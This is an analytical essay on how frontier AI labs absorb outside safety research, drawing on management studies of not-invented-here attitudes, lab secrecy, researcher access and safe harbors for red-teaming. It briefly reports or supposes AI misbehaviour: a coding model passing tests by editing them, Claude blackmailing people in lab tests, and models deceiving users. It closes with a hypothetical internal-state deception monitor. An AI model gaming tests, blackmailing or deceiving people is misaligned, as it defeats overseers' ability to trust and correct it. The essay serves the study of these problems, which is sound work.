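Both groups worked for NASA during the same experiment, so its budget or general culture can't easily explain the difference between them. This makes the study a useful complement to research that compares whole firms. However, the engineers weren't randomly assigned to the groups. Those who became solution seekers may have had problems that suited the public better, or reputations so secure that they had little to lose. In that case, their new identity could have been as much a result of good experiences with outsiders as a cause of them. Ten of the 14 problems also had no solution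 after three months, so an engineer who doubted that the public could do her job had a reason besides defensiveness.

Many safety researchers presumably joined a frontier lab to solve problems themselves, so an outside solution might threaten them in the same way. But AI researchers also build on outsiders' papers all the time, so they may already think of themselves as solution seekers.

### Too many suggestions

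People can favor familiar ideas without having anything against outsiders. In *Distant search, narrow attention* (2015), Piezunka and Dahlander studied organizations that invite suggestions from the public, usually to get knowledge they don't have ("distant search"). If many people respond, the organization has more suggestions than it can properly consider ("crowding").

Dahlander and Piezunka asked whether organizations that seek distant knowledge then pay attention to it, and whether crowding makes a difference. In their research summary, *Companies failing to tap full potential of crowdsourcing* (2014), they say they tested this on data that tracked suggestions over time. When there was crowding, organizations concentrated on suggestions close to what they already knew. Greve, who discussed the paper on his blog, writes that crowding increases the disadvantage distant ideas already have,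 so a distant idea in a crowded pool must be exceptional to get used.

Suppose a reviewer has ten hours to spend on outside suggestions. If she receives 20, she can give each of them half an hour, which is enough to look up an unfamiliar method. If she receives 600, she has one minute for each. In a minute she can recognize a good idea of a kind she has seen before, but an idea from another field will look confusing.

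In INSEAD's *Crowdsourcing is not a numbers game*, Piezunka argues that ignoring distant suggestions hurts innovation because they are the most likely to contain something new. That is true of the best ones, but many are probably useless, and a reviewer with one minute may be right to favor what she understands. Measuring how much organizations lose would require finding out how the ignored ideas would have performed.

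Rejecting outside ideas can also change what outsiders offer. Park, Piezunka and Dahlander (2024) argue that contributors infer what an organization wants from the ideas it has picked before, and that those whose ideas don't match tend to stop submitting. Eventually the organization may receive only familiar ideas and sincerely conclude that outsiders have nothing new to say. In AI safety, this could happen if outside researchers noticed that labs only picked up work similar to the labs' own and chose their next projects to match.

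If staff reject outside ideas because their attention is limited, an organization should accept more unfamiliar ideas when it has fewer to read or employs more readers. If the not-invented-here (NIH) explanation is right and staff are prejudiced against outsiders, a lighter workload won't help much, since they will have more time to think of objections.

### When outsiders' ideas look better

Managers sometimes make the opposite mistake and prefer outsiders' knowledge to their own company's. In the 1980s American companies greatly admired Japanese management, including ideas about quality that the American W. Edwards Deming had developed. Many American managers had ignored his ideas until Japanese companies took them up. Menon and Pfeffer (2003), in *Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge*, used two company cases and surveys to try to explain this preference.

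Managers at Fresh Choice, an American chain of salad buffet restaurants, admired a much smaller competitor called Zoopa. When business was bad, they tried out roasted chicken and pizza, which Zoopa already served. After Fresh Choice bought Zoopa, Fresh Choice's managers thought much less of Zoopa's ideas. Menon and Pfeffer had started their research three months before the merger to study knowledge transfer in general, and they did not expect this result. They conducted 26 interviews with the whole top management team and staff lower down.

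Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory developed Documents.com, a web service for printing, summarizing and translating documents, but the company showed little interest. Xerox valued the same kind of technology more highly when an outside company, Impresse, developed it independently. Menon and Pfeffer based this case on 13 interviews with researchers and managers.

The two cases make up for each other's weaknesses. Fresh Choice might have lost interest in Zoopa because it had learned everything it could, or because mergers cause bad feeling, but neither explanation fits Xerox. Xerox compared two different groups of inventors, a problem that doesn't arise with Fresh Choice, which changed its mind about the same company. Timing is harder to rule out, because Documents.com began in early 1995 and a web service may have looked like a better investment a few years later, whoever offered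 it. Menon and Pfeffer also went to Xerox to study how it valued inside and outside knowledge, so we can't infer from the case how common the preference is.

They propose two causes, status and scarcity. Colleagues compete for promotions and pay, so a manager who praises a colleague's idea helps a direct rival. Learning from a competing firm doesn't help a rival inside the company, and the manager may get credit for watching the market. Scarcity matters because managers can examine a colleague's idea closely and see its flaws, while an outsider's idea is hard to get hold of, which hides its flaws and makes it seem special.

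Menon, Thompson and Choi (2006), in *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge*, tested the part about status in three studies. The more threatened people felt by an external rival, the more they pursued that rival's knowledge. The reverse was true for internal rivals. People expected to lose more personal status by using an internal rival's knowledge, so they valued it less. Both patterns weakened when people first thought about something that made them feel good about themselves (self-affirmation). This is good evidence that self-esteem is involved. But the finding about external rivals fits poorly with Hussinger and Wastyn's expectation that a threat from a competitor would make people reject the competitor's ideas.

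### Who loses face?

The studies conflict partly because they made different comparisons. Hussinger and Wastyn compared firms that used competitors' knowledge with firms that didn't, while Menon and Pfeffer compared how managers valued outsiders' and insiders' knowledge. A firm's staff could dislike a competitor's idea and dislike a colleague's idea even more. The German data contain a hint of resistance within companies. Among the most profitable firms, those that belonged to a larger corporate group were much more likely to report resistance, which Hussinger and Wastyn interpret as staff defending themselves against other units of the same group.

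The studies also looked at different stages of adopting an idea. Menon and Pfeffer emphasize that valuing knowledge is different from transferring it, and that an outside idea's flaws become visible once a firm tries to implement it. The same firm could provide evidence for both sides if its managers were enthusiastic about a competitor's idea and started a project, but the engineers who had to carry it out resisted.

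The explanation that most plausibly reconciles the findings is that people's reactions to an idea depend on whose status suffers if the firm adopts it. On this view, people have no fixed preference for inside or outside knowledge. They resist knowledge that makes them personally look worse, and seek knowledge that makes them look better or helps them beat a rival. A chief executive who copies a competitor looks alert, but the engineer whose design is replaced looks as if he got it wrong. It makes little difference to him whether the better design came from another company or from the next office.

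This explanation also fits NASA, where the engineers who resisted were those who felt that other people's solutions devalued their own work. But I would treat it as a hypothesis, because none of these studies varied both the decision-maker's job and the source of the idea. A fairly cheap experiment could give managers and engineers the same technical proposal, telling some that a colleague wrote it and others that it came from a rival firm or a university. Half of the engineers would have a competing design of their own. If loss of status is the cause, those engineers should be the most negative, regardless of where they were told the proposal came from.

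A frontier lab's head of safety and a researcher on her team might react very differently to another lab's published method, because she may worry about falling behind while he may have spent a year on an alternative.

### Can anyone measure the attitude?

Early researchers inferred not-invented-here (NIH) syndrome from how little a team communicated with outsiders, but a team may do so little for many other reasons. Later researchers tried to measure the attitude itself, usually by asking people about it.

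The most direct way to measure a not-invented-here (NIH) attitude is self-report. Hannen and colleagues asked people who had worked with an outside partner to rate the information they received on six scales, such as trustworthy to untrustworthy and high quality to low quality. The ratings were highly consistent with each other, but a scale like this can't distinguish prejudice from good judgement. If a partner really did supply poor information, an honest rating would be recorded as a strong NIH attitude. People may also not want to admit, or may not realize, that they are biased.

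Another way to measure not-invented-here (NIH) attitudes is to ask someone to describe other people's. Burcharth and colleagues (2014) surveyed 331 Danish manufacturers this way, with three questions about employees in general. A respondent may be more candid about colleagues than about himself. However, he has to guess what they think from what they do, so he may report an NIH attitude whenever he has seen them reject something he liked. This method also gives one number for a whole firm, even though the attitude probably differs a lot between employees.

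The average scores in these surveys are surprisingly low. On seven-point scales where 4 is neutral and higher numbers mean a stronger NIH attitude, the averages that Hannen and colleagues list from their own and earlier studies run from about 2.2 to 3.7. If people answered honestly, the typical respondent mildly favors outside knowledge, and a minority hold the NIH attitude. Hannen and colleagues point out that their own sample, which had the lowest average, consisted of projects that already involved an outside partner, where one would expect less NIH.

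Antons, Declerck and colleagues (2017) developed implicit measures alongside explicit ones in *Assessing the not-invented-here syndrome* to get around the limits of asking people directly. An implicit association test measures how quickly people sort words when, for example, one field of knowledge shares a key with pleasant words and another shares a key with unpleasant ones, and then when the pairings are swapped. Someone who sorts faster with one pairing probably associates those things in memory, whatever they say in a questionnaire. The answer that looks best is harder to give on this test than on a questionnaire.

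When Hannen and colleagues checked their questionnaire against such a test, the correlation was 0.44, so the two share only about a fifth of their variation and clearly don't measure the same thing. The check used attitudes toward two fields, management and mechanical engineering, because the researchers had developed the scale that way. It is therefore better evidence about prejudice against other fields than about prejudice against other companies. And an engineer who is slow to associate a field with pleasant words won't necessarily reject a sound proposal from it.

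All these methods measure an attitude. They can't show whether it caused a particular refusal, because lockout could have produced the same refusal without any prejudice. Outsiders who suspect a frontier lab of NIH usually don't have survey answers, only what the lab's employees have said about the idea.

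## How does what labs keep to themselves affect what outsiders can offer them?

Outsiders can aim their work at a lab's problems only if they know what the problems are. The German engineering firms that turned down every proposal had at least published their questions. An outside safety researcher often has to guess, because frontier labs keep much of the relevant information confidential, such as how they trained their latest models and what went wrong during training.

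Some of this secrecy may come from a negative attitude to letting outsiders use the firm's own knowledge. This not-sold-here (NSH) attitude is the mirror image of the not-invented-here (NIH) attitude. Some researchers call it "not-shared-here", which fits safety research better because labs mostly publish or keep that research rather than sell it. Refusing to share doesn't prove that someone has the attitude. An engineer who won't license her company's best design to its main competitor may be right to refuse. She has an NSH attitude if she would still refuse after learning that the company had nothing to lose.

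Lichtenthaler and Ernst (2006), in *Attitudes to Externally Organising Knowledge Management Tasks*, describe six attitudes a firm's staff may hold towards involving outsiders in acquiring, storing and exploiting knowledge. For each of these three tasks, staff may view outside involvement too negatively or too positively.

| Task | Too negative about outsiders | Too positive about outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
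| Acquiring knowledge | Not-invented-here | Buy-in |
| Storing knowledge | All-stored-here | Relate-out |
| Exploiting knowledge | Only-used-here | Sell-out |

"Only-used-here" describes the same attitude as NSH. The Xerox managers who ignored their own laboratory's web service and then admired an outside company's version had something like a buy-in attitude. Storing knowledge with outsiders means relying on partners to hold it. If a lab left all its expertise on biological weapons to a contractor, for example, it might have nobody who could judge the contractor's reports. The last column matters for safety too, because a lab can share too much, for instance by publishing a working method for defeating its own safeguards.

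### The NSH attitude in other firms

*Is Your Company Ready for Open Innovation?* (Lichtenthaler, Hoegl and Muethel, 2011) sorts companies by both attitudes, using what MIT Sloan Management Review describes as a large benchmarking study of German industrial companies.

| Group | NIH attitude | NSH attitude | Share of companies | Rank by average return on sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology Brokers | Weak | Weak | 16.1% | 1 |
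| Technology Sponges | Weak | Strong | 21.3% | 2 |
| Technology Isolationists | Strong | Strong | 36.0% | 3 |
| Technology Fountains | Strong | Weak | 26.6% | 4 |

The table's rows add up to about 63 percent of companies with a strong NIH attitude and about 57 percent with a strong NSH attitude. If the two were unrelated, 36 percent of companies would have both and 16 percent neither, which is almost exactly what the table shows. On these figures, a company's secrecy doesn't help predict how it treats outside ideas.

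However, the figures deserve little weight. Journals have retracted 16 of Lichtenthaler's papers, and Retraction Watch attributes the retractions to data irregularities. The 2011 article cites one of the retracted papers, *Not-Sold-Here* (2010), which developed the NSH concept and tested it on 152 firms. According to the retraction notice, the paper left out closely related earlier work by its first two authors, and its key results might well disappear if the analysis included the variables from that work. The six attitudes remain usable as definitions because they don't depend on data. The ranking by profit would be hard to interpret even with sound data, since profitable companies may be able to afford more openness.

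*Neither invented nor shared here* (Burcharth, Præst Knudsen and Søndergaard, 2014) provides independent evidence from a survey of Danish manufacturers that covered both not-invented-here (NIH) and not-shared-here (NSH) attitudes. According to Hannen and colleagues' summary, firms with a stronger NIH attitude adopted fewer inbound practices, but both general professional training and training in creativity and innovation weakened this effect. Training did not weaken the effect of NSH on outbound practices.

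One possible reason is that training helps staff understand outside ideas, which removes one reason to reject them, but doesn't change what a firm stands to lose when a competitor gets its knowledge. If so, training its staff won't make a lab more open. But the survey can't show that training caused the difference, and training's direct link with the not-invented-here (NIH) attitude was very weak (a correlation of −0.127, which accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation).

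Roldán Bravo, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues (2022), in *How open innovation practices drive innovation performance*, analyzed 274 questionnaires from employees of 16 Spanish banks. Respondents who reported more outbound innovation tended to report less NSH, and those who reported less NSH tended to rate their bank's innovation slightly higher. The link was clear only among respondents who rated their branch highly on desorptive capacity, the ability to spot knowledge worth transferring and help others use it. Since the same people supplied all the ratings, much of this pattern could reflect how well employees think of their employer. Desorptive capacity is still a useful idea for AI labs, because a lab might be willing to let outsiders study a model but have nobody free to prepare the data, set up the accounts and answer questions.

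Even firms that practice open innovation share less knowledge than they take in. In *Managing open innovation survey report*, an average of 35 percent of projects had an inbound component, while about 8 percent led to outbound activities. *The Adoption of Open Innovation in Large Firms* attributes the imbalance partly to worries about protecting intellectual property. That is a judgment about appropriability, and it may be correct. A lab could publish little for the same reason, even if nobody on its staff has an NSH attitude.

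### From secrecy to less useful research

Suppose a lab discovers that its coding model sometimes passes tests by editing them. The lab tells nobody. An outside group working on a similar problem has only a small, freely available model and some toy puzzles to study. It publishes a method for detecting cheating that works well on the puzzles. The lab's engineers can't tell whether the method would work on their model without redoing most of the research, so they put the paper aside. The outsiders hear nothing and plan their next project the same way.

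In this example, secrecy makes the outsiders' work less targeted and therefore harder for the lab to absorb. After reading several papers that don't fit their systems, the engineers may also conclude that outsiders have little to offer and see even less reason to tell them anything. To an observer, this would look like an ordinary not-invented-here attitude, although the lab's own secrecy had caused it.

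This account is an inference from research on other kinds of firm, with direct evidence from AI only for its first step. Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed AI researchers for *Structured Access for Third Party Research* and found that insufficient access to models frequently limits research, but that the access people need varies greatly by field. Someone looking for prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards may need only the chatbot, while someone studying how a model represents a lie needs to see the numbers inside the model. Secrecy should therefore harm some fields much more than others.

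The later steps are more doubtful. Outsiders who don't know a lab's approach may try something its staff would never have considered. They can also check a lab's published experiment by repeating it in a different setting. If the lab's staff have no time to read outside papers, better targeting won't help much.

A lab could test the inference when more researchers apply for access than it can accept. It would randomly assign applicants to three groups, one with access to the model and regular contact with staff, one with contact only, and one with neither. Random assignment is needed because labs presumably give access to people whose work they already value, which would make it misleading to compare outsiders who have access with those who don't. After a year or two, the lab would compare how far it had taken up each group's results, from noticing them to using them routinely. The contact-only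 group is needed because knowing someone at the lab may get a paper read whether or not the research has improved.

An easier test would use a change in a lab's policy. If a lab starts to let outsiders fine-tune its models (train them further on new data), its uptake of research that depends on fine-tuning should rise relative to its uptake of other research.

### Safety research that labs don't publish

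*On closed-door AI safety research* (2025), by a participant in the research training program MATS, draws on public statements and on what current and former lab employees said their companies publish. Current and former employees differ on how much OpenAI publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote that most of its safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said that it publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. He added that he may be better than most at ignoring pushback. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met pushback on several projects that drew attention to such risks.

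French-Owen and Gao could both be right, because French-Owen was also counting work on topics like hate speech and self-harm. That category is much larger and probably includes a lot of routine engineering.

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind researchers had to wait six months before publishing "strategic" papers on generative AI and had to convince several colleagues first. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company was especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Two Anthropic researchers, one asked in late 2023 and the other in 2025, said they had considerable freedom to publish and were limited mainly by the time it takes. This evidence all comes from a handful of people who were willing to talk. All three labs have also published important safety research, so the question is how much they leave out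 and why.

The most mundane reason labs leave work unpublished is the effort of writing it up. The MATS participant thinks mundane reasons like this probably explain most unpublished work. A good paper takes weeks to write, and a small improvement to a known method may not seem worth the time. Outsiders then repeat experiments a lab has already done. They may also skip an obvious project because they assume a lab must be working on it. Short, informal research notes would take little effort and prevent some of this.

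The risk of misuse is often an excellent reason for secrecy. If a lab publishes a working attack on a model that millions of people use, criminals can use it too. Some safety research also makes models more capable, and a lab may reasonably not want to pass that on to less careful developers. Future models might also learn to misbehave by training on papers about misbehaving AI. In these cases secrecy may be worth the loss to outside research, though a lab can sometimes share the details with a few researchers who agree to keep them confidential.

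Competition is a weaker excuse for secrecy, at least from the public's point of view. Business customers pay for reliable models, and a lab that is ready for a strict new law gains if its rivals aren't. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this motive in the self-driving car industry, where people they interviewed saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. One called data "the new gold", and another found it crazy how many companies' cars drove around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data over and over.

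A commenter on the MATS participant's post argued that the comparison is limited because an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone, whichever lab they bought from, so a customer has little reason to pay extra for a vendor that makes one less likely. If that is right, competition gives labs a motive to hide methods that make models more reliable in daily use, but much less motive to hide those that only reduce the risk of catastrophe.

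Fear of bad publicity probably does the most harm to outside research. Another commenter complained that newspapers vilified Claude after Anthropic reported that the model had blackmailed people in tests, while labs that published no such research escaped criticism. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said it was much harder to publish a problem there without also publishing a solution. That practice is understandable, but it withholds the information outsiders need to do targeted work. By the time outsiders hear of the problem, the lab has its own solution, and the engineer who built it has a reason to defend it against any they propose.

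Secrecy between labs may help them take in outside research. A lab that can't copy its rivals' safety methods has to employ people who can develop its own, and those people will be better at understanding outside work of all kinds. But this helps only if customers or regulators demand safety. Otherwise the lab may do without such methods.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lets labs share information with each other without publishing it. In March 2025 it announced that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to share information on threats, vulnerabilities and worrying advances in capability. The public description of the agreement doesn't mention sharing methods for reducing those risks. Even if the members do share them, a university researcher would learn about them only if someone passed the information on.

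### Access to the models

Outsiders would not need some of these papers if they could examine the models themselves. Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI labs can boost external safety research* (July 2024) lists what each lab offered outside researchers. Two later comparisons by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, show what had changed. The table combines his list with the institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025).

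| Lab | Access in July 2024 | Fine-tuning and downloads in November 2025 | Leading model in November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | No fine-tuning or deep access, with one exception | Fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| OpenAI | Fine-tuning of GPT-3.5, and of GPT-4 for selected users | Fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini; two smaller models to download | GPT-5 |
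| Google DeepMind | No deep access to its best models; smaller Gemma models to download | Gemma models to download | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit, was the exception at Anthropic. He had the same access as an employee, according to the institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). Anthropic also gave safety researchers free use of its models, typically worth $1,000.

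Outsiders could thus do more by late 2025 than in mid-2024, but not on the models that mattered most. This makes it harder for them to target their research, because some failures may appear only in the most capable models. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek let anyone download their leading models, so outsiders had good models to study. But a finding about DeepSeek's model may not carry over to Anthropic's, and Anthropic's staff would have to spend time checking whether it does.

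The labs have a serious argument for these limits, since fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's two comparisons conflict for that reason. One covers whether labs support outside research, including through deeper access, and the other covers whether they protect their safeguards from fine-tuning. A lab could satisfy both by giving deep access only to researchers it has vetted, but it would then also be choosing who gets to criticize it.

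By mid-2026, vetting had become important in cybersecurity. OpenAI had released a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails for selected defenders to use in finding bugs and studying malware. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes security companies, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure rushing to get access. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, sees a growing pattern of labs restricting releases on security grounds.

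This kind of access lets people use a model. *Model access for third parties* distinguishes this from studying a model, which it argues depends much more on fine-tuning, seeing the model's internals, and writing the beginning of its answer. Companies have had only weak incentives to build such tools for outsiders. A less restricted model may therefore help a security firm report bugs, but it hardly helps a researcher who wants to know why the model deceives people.

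Outsiders may also be studying something different from what the lab deploys. RUSI's *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes a model from a system, which is the model together with its filters, data and user interface. The same model can carry different risks in different systems. An outsider who finds a weakness in the bare model may not know that a filter already catches it, in which case the lab will find her report less useful than she expects.

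### Testing without an invitation

Anyone can test a released model as a customer, but the usual terms of use then apply. To find out whether a chatbot will help build a weapon, a researcher has to ask it for help, which looks like the misuse that the terms forbid. According to the Future of Life Institute, standard usage policies apply even to researchers with free credits from Anthropic. A researcher who loses her account may be unable to continue her project, and fear of a lawsuit may keep her from reporting what she found.

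*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes a safe harbor as a remedy, meaning a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. For AI testing, the promise would need to cover account closures as well as lawsuits, because a company can close an account without going to court. It would also need conditions, since a criminal can claim to be doing research. A lab might, for example, require testers to report dangerous findings privately and give it time to fix the problems before they publish.

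A safe harbor matters most for testers a lab would not have chosen. Labs can already make private arrangements with people they trust, including evaluators who work inside the company. Uninvited testers are more likely to look where the lab hasn't, and without protection, some of their findings will never reach even the first stage of uptake.

### Outsiders who withhold their own work

Outsiders sometimes keep their own research secret. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, announced that it would keep most new results internal unless it specifically decided to release them. It worried that some of its results might help others build more capable AI before anyone knew how to make that AI safe. It also wanted its researchers to think freely, without asking whether each idea would be dangerous to publish.

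A lab can't take in work it never sees, so neither the lab's ignorance nor its prejudice explains why such work goes unused. Withholding the work also makes it harder to judge, because outside experts can't find its mistakes and nobody can say how much the labs have missed.

The worry is reasonable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a way to make AI do what people want. It also made chatbots useful enough to sell, and the profits paid for more research into capabilities. People still disagree about whether the technique has made the world safer on balance.

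Outside research that fits closely with how labs build their models is the easiest for them to absorb, but for the same reason it is often the most likely to make those models more capable. A theorem about idealized agents is safer to publish, though labs are much less likely to use it. A researcher could share her method privately with the lab she trusts most, but that may help the lab pull ahead of its competitors, who would then feel pressure to hurry.

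## Which outside safety ideas do these theories predict labs will take in?

A lab is most likely to take in an outside safety idea if its staff can understand the idea and accept it without losing face, and if the company gains from using it. The last condition makes it hard to apply research on other firms to safety, because much safety work costs a lab money and earns it nothing. Cohen and Levinthal were writing about knowledge with "commercial ends", and they assumed in their model that a firm's profits rise with what it knows.

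### Knowledge that doesn't pay

When knowledge is profitable, a firm that can learn something also has a reason to learn it. Without the profit, a lab may be able to learn something but not bother, or may even prefer not to know. For example, a lab that tests whether its new model could help someone build a weapon may have to delay the release, which it could avoid by not running the test.

Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, found hints of this motive. They interviewed 16 people who had worked at 13 companies and knew how those companies set priorities for responsible AI, which mainly meant fairness and bias. One person mentioned uncertainty over whether the work itself might create risk for a company, and pointed out that even a weak lawsuit could reveal embarrassing things. The interviews took place in 2023 and covered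 companies in industries such as finance, healthcare and entertainment, so they are only indirect evidence about frontier labs.

In research on absorptive capacity, the nearest thing to safety work is environmental protection, which also costs firms money and benefits people who aren't their customers. For *Under the Tip of the Iceberg*, Delmas, Hoffmann and Kuss (2011) surveyed German chemical companies and got complete answers from 157. They asked about environmental measures that went beyond what the law required, such as redesigning a process to pollute less. They also asked how well each company acquired and used new knowledge in general, for instance how closely its departments worked together to find it.

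Delmas and colleagues found that companies with more absorptive capacity did more for the environment. Among companies with equal management support for environmental work, one standard deviation more absorptive capacity went with 0.15 standard deviations more environmental activity. But absorptive capacity also went with stronger management support (0.31), which went with more environmental activity (0.70). Multiplying these two figures gives an indirect effect of about 0.22, and Delmas and colleagues put the total effect at 0.36.

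By these estimates, management support matters more than a company's ability to learn. But the figure for management support is probably too high. The same questionnaire covered both management support and environmental activity, so an environmental director proud of her company may have rated both generously. The survey also covered only one point in time, so some of the companies' absorptive capacity may have resulted from their environmental work.

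A more serious limitation for anyone interested in safety is that environmental measures are often profitable. A factory that wastes less, for example, buys less raw material. The companies that did more for the environment also reported that they gained a larger advantage over competitors by doing it, in costs, reputation or innovation. The survey didn't separate measures that saved money from those that only cost money, so it can't show that absorptive capacity helps a firm take in knowledge that it would lose money by using.

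*Untangling Environmental Strategies with Absorptive Capacity* (Kuss, Hoffmann and Hamprecht, 2007) proposed an earlier model in which a firm's potential capacity (what it can understand) limits which environmental strategy it can develop, and its realized capacity (its ability to act on that knowledge) determines how much it gains from the strategy. If this is right, a lab that doesn't understand a hazard can't form a sensible policy on it, even with good intentions.

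The evidence for that model was anecdotal and came from the chemical company BASF. Two of its authors then worked on the 2011 survey, which gave this division little support. None of the four abilities it measured (acquiring, assimilating, transforming and exploiting knowledge) clearly predicted environmental activity on its own, but the four combined did.

*Absorptive capacity, adopting change and compliance practice in occupational health & safety* (2025) is closer to the case of safety rules. It draws on interviews with auditors, managers and other experts in Australia and New Zealand about organizations that moved from basic to advanced workplace safety standards. Knowledge of the standards made the move easier. Knowledge from other areas helped organizations change faster, but this depended on whether their leaders saw value in the standards. The interviews can't show how much each factor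 contributed. A safety certificate may also help a firm win customers, so this knowledge may be profitable too.

These studies support using absorptive capacity to predict which safety ideas a lab can understand. They don't show that a lab will act on an idea when doing so loses money and no law or customer requires it. Predicting whether a lab will use an idea therefore also requires a separate assumption about what the lab gains from it.

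### Six predictions

The predictions below are inferences from other firms, and each assumes that the ideas being compared are otherwise alike.

Uptake should be higher for ideas close to machine learning, because people learn by connecting new material to what they already know. In Cohen and Levinthal's example, programmers who knew Pascal seemed to take up software engineering practices more readily than those who knew Fortran, because Pascal's structure was closer to the principles behind the practices. Similarly, labs will probably consider a new way to train models to refuse harmful requests sooner than a nuclear engineer's method for tracing how small faults combine into an accident. This advantage should be largest at the first two stages of uptake, when staff notice an idea and test it.

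Labs should also be more likely to take in an idea that comes with a full write-up and working code, because staff then need less expertise to use it. With the code, an engineer might try a method in an afternoon instead of taking three weeks to rebuild it from a paper. But she can run a test without understanding what the score means, so code should help a lab test an idea more than it helps the lab use the idea well.

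Labs will probably prefer ideas aimed at a problem they already have, because targeted knowledge takes less work to apply and a busy reader quickly recognizes its relevance. But the lab has to know that it has the problem. Timing probably matters too. Five of the people Wang and colleagues interviewed had found it helpful to attach fairness work to changes their company was already making, and one had used a move to new hardware this way. A team might accept a proposal for a better filter while rebuilding its filters and reject the same proposal a month later.

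Labs are likely to take in cheaper ideas more readily than expensive ones, partly to save money. Cohen and Levinthal thought the cost of absorbing other people's research could also help explain why joint research ventures between firms tend to start in, or drift toward, areas where the results are cheap for members to use. Nine of Wang and colleagues' 16 interviewees said companies were far more likely to adopt easier measures. For an AI lab, the burden includes computing, release delays and worse answers for customers. The lab pays to test a method once but may pay to run it on every answer its model gives, so cost should matter most at the last two stages.

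Usefulness to the product should matter at those stages too, because a lab can capture some of the profit from a method that makes its model more reliable, but little of the benefit from one that only protects third parties. Ten of the 16 interviewees described responsible AI as secondary to the product's usefulness and the company's finances. When a team wanted more data, one interviewee told them that a more transparent product would get users to talk more. The same person said of their own team, "We try not to be a gate. We try to be a steering wheel." By this logic, labs should accept an idea that changes how they build a model more readily than one that might stop them from releasing it. However, Wang and colleagues were looking for what had persuaded companies in the past, so they probably heard less about good arguments that failed.

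Finally, labs should be more likely to take in an idea if staff don't see its source as a rival or critic. Research on the not-invented-here (NIH) attitude suggests that people reject knowledge that makes them look bad. That research was about rivals, and extending it to critics is a guess, though a natural one. An engineer who has read an activist's claim that her lab is reckless may not want to admit that the activist's proposal is good. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees had been told that outside advisers can get some things done more easily than employees can. This shows that being an outsider can help, but it doesn't contradict the prediction, because a company that pays for advice has already decided to listen.

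| Property of the idea | Predicted effect | Theory | Observation that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close to machine learning | More uptake, mainly noticing and testing | Absorptive capacity | Labs test ideas from law or safety engineering as often as machine-learning ideas of similar cost and value |
| Written down and runnable as code | More uptake, mainly testing | Absorptive capacity | Methods with code get no further than similar methods without it |
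| Aimed at a problem the lab already has | More uptake at every stage | Absorptive capacity; limited attention | Labs take up work on problems they have never met just as readily |
| Cheap to apply | More uptake, mainly use and routine | Economics; absorptive capacity | Labs often choose the more expensive of two methods that work equally well |
| Useful to the product | More uptake, mainly use and routine | Appropriability | Labs keep using methods that lose them customers, with no outside pressure to do so |
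| From a rival or critic | Less uptake, mainly use | NIH attitude | Staff rate the same proposal equally highly whoever's name is on it |

None of the theories assigns weights to these properties, so they don't predict what a lab will do with an idea that has three in its favor and three against it.

### Where the theories disagree

Suppose a lab publishes a clear method, with code, for making models resist a common attack. A competing lab's absorptive capacity makes it more likely to adopt the method, but the not-invented-here (NIH) attitude makes adoption less likely, at least among engineers who have built their own defense.

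If the reaction depends on whose status suffers, a rival's idea should move quickly at first and then slow down. Managers would ask for a test, and even if it went well, the engineers would find reasons to keep their own design. They might eventually rebuild the method under a new name so they could take some of the credit. To check this, one could compare how long ideas from rivals and from universities take to get from a successful test to use in a released model. If rivals' ideas take no longer, the NIH attitude is probably not holding them up.

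The theories also make conflicting predictions about specialist teams. Absorptive capacity alone predicts that a lab with its own team working on deception will use more outside work on the subject than a lab without one, because the team can judge new papers. But those papers might replace the team's own work, so its members may feel threatened by them. A lab without a team avoids this problem but may have nobody to read the papers. Both effects could be real, in which case specialists would make a lab more likely to test outside ideas but less likely to use the ones that compete with their own.

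The theories disagree less about ideas from distant fields. A machine-learning engineer will find an aviation regulator's proposal hard to apply, but she doesn't compare herself with aviation regulators, so accepting it shouldn't hurt her pride. She may still be prejudiced against regulators in general, so if she rejects the proposal, either that prejudice or her ignorance of aviation could explain it.

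### Two invented examples

Suppose a university group releases a small program that detects deceptive answers. The program reads the numbers inside a model as the model writes, and estimates whether the answer contradicts what the model internally represents as true. The group has tested the program on a model anyone can download and has published the code.

The detector is close to machine learning, and staff can run it. A university is not a direct competitor, although the lab may have a team with a detector of its own. The detector addresses a problem the lab already has only if staff have caught their own models deceiving people. This suggests that the lab will notice the detector and test it within weeks or months.

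It is harder to predict whether a lab will use the detector on a released model, because the drawbacks depend on what the lab does with the results. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, and the detector catches 90 percent of those but also flags 2 percent of honest answers. Out of a million answers, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 19,980. If the lab blocked every flagged answer, it would block about 22 honest answers for each deceptive one, and customers would complain. If it only saved the flagged answers for staff to study, the false alarms would take up some staff time, but customers wouldn't notice them. The lab is therefore much more likely to use the detector for research and monitoring than as a filter, and it may have good reasons if it tests the detector but never filters with it.

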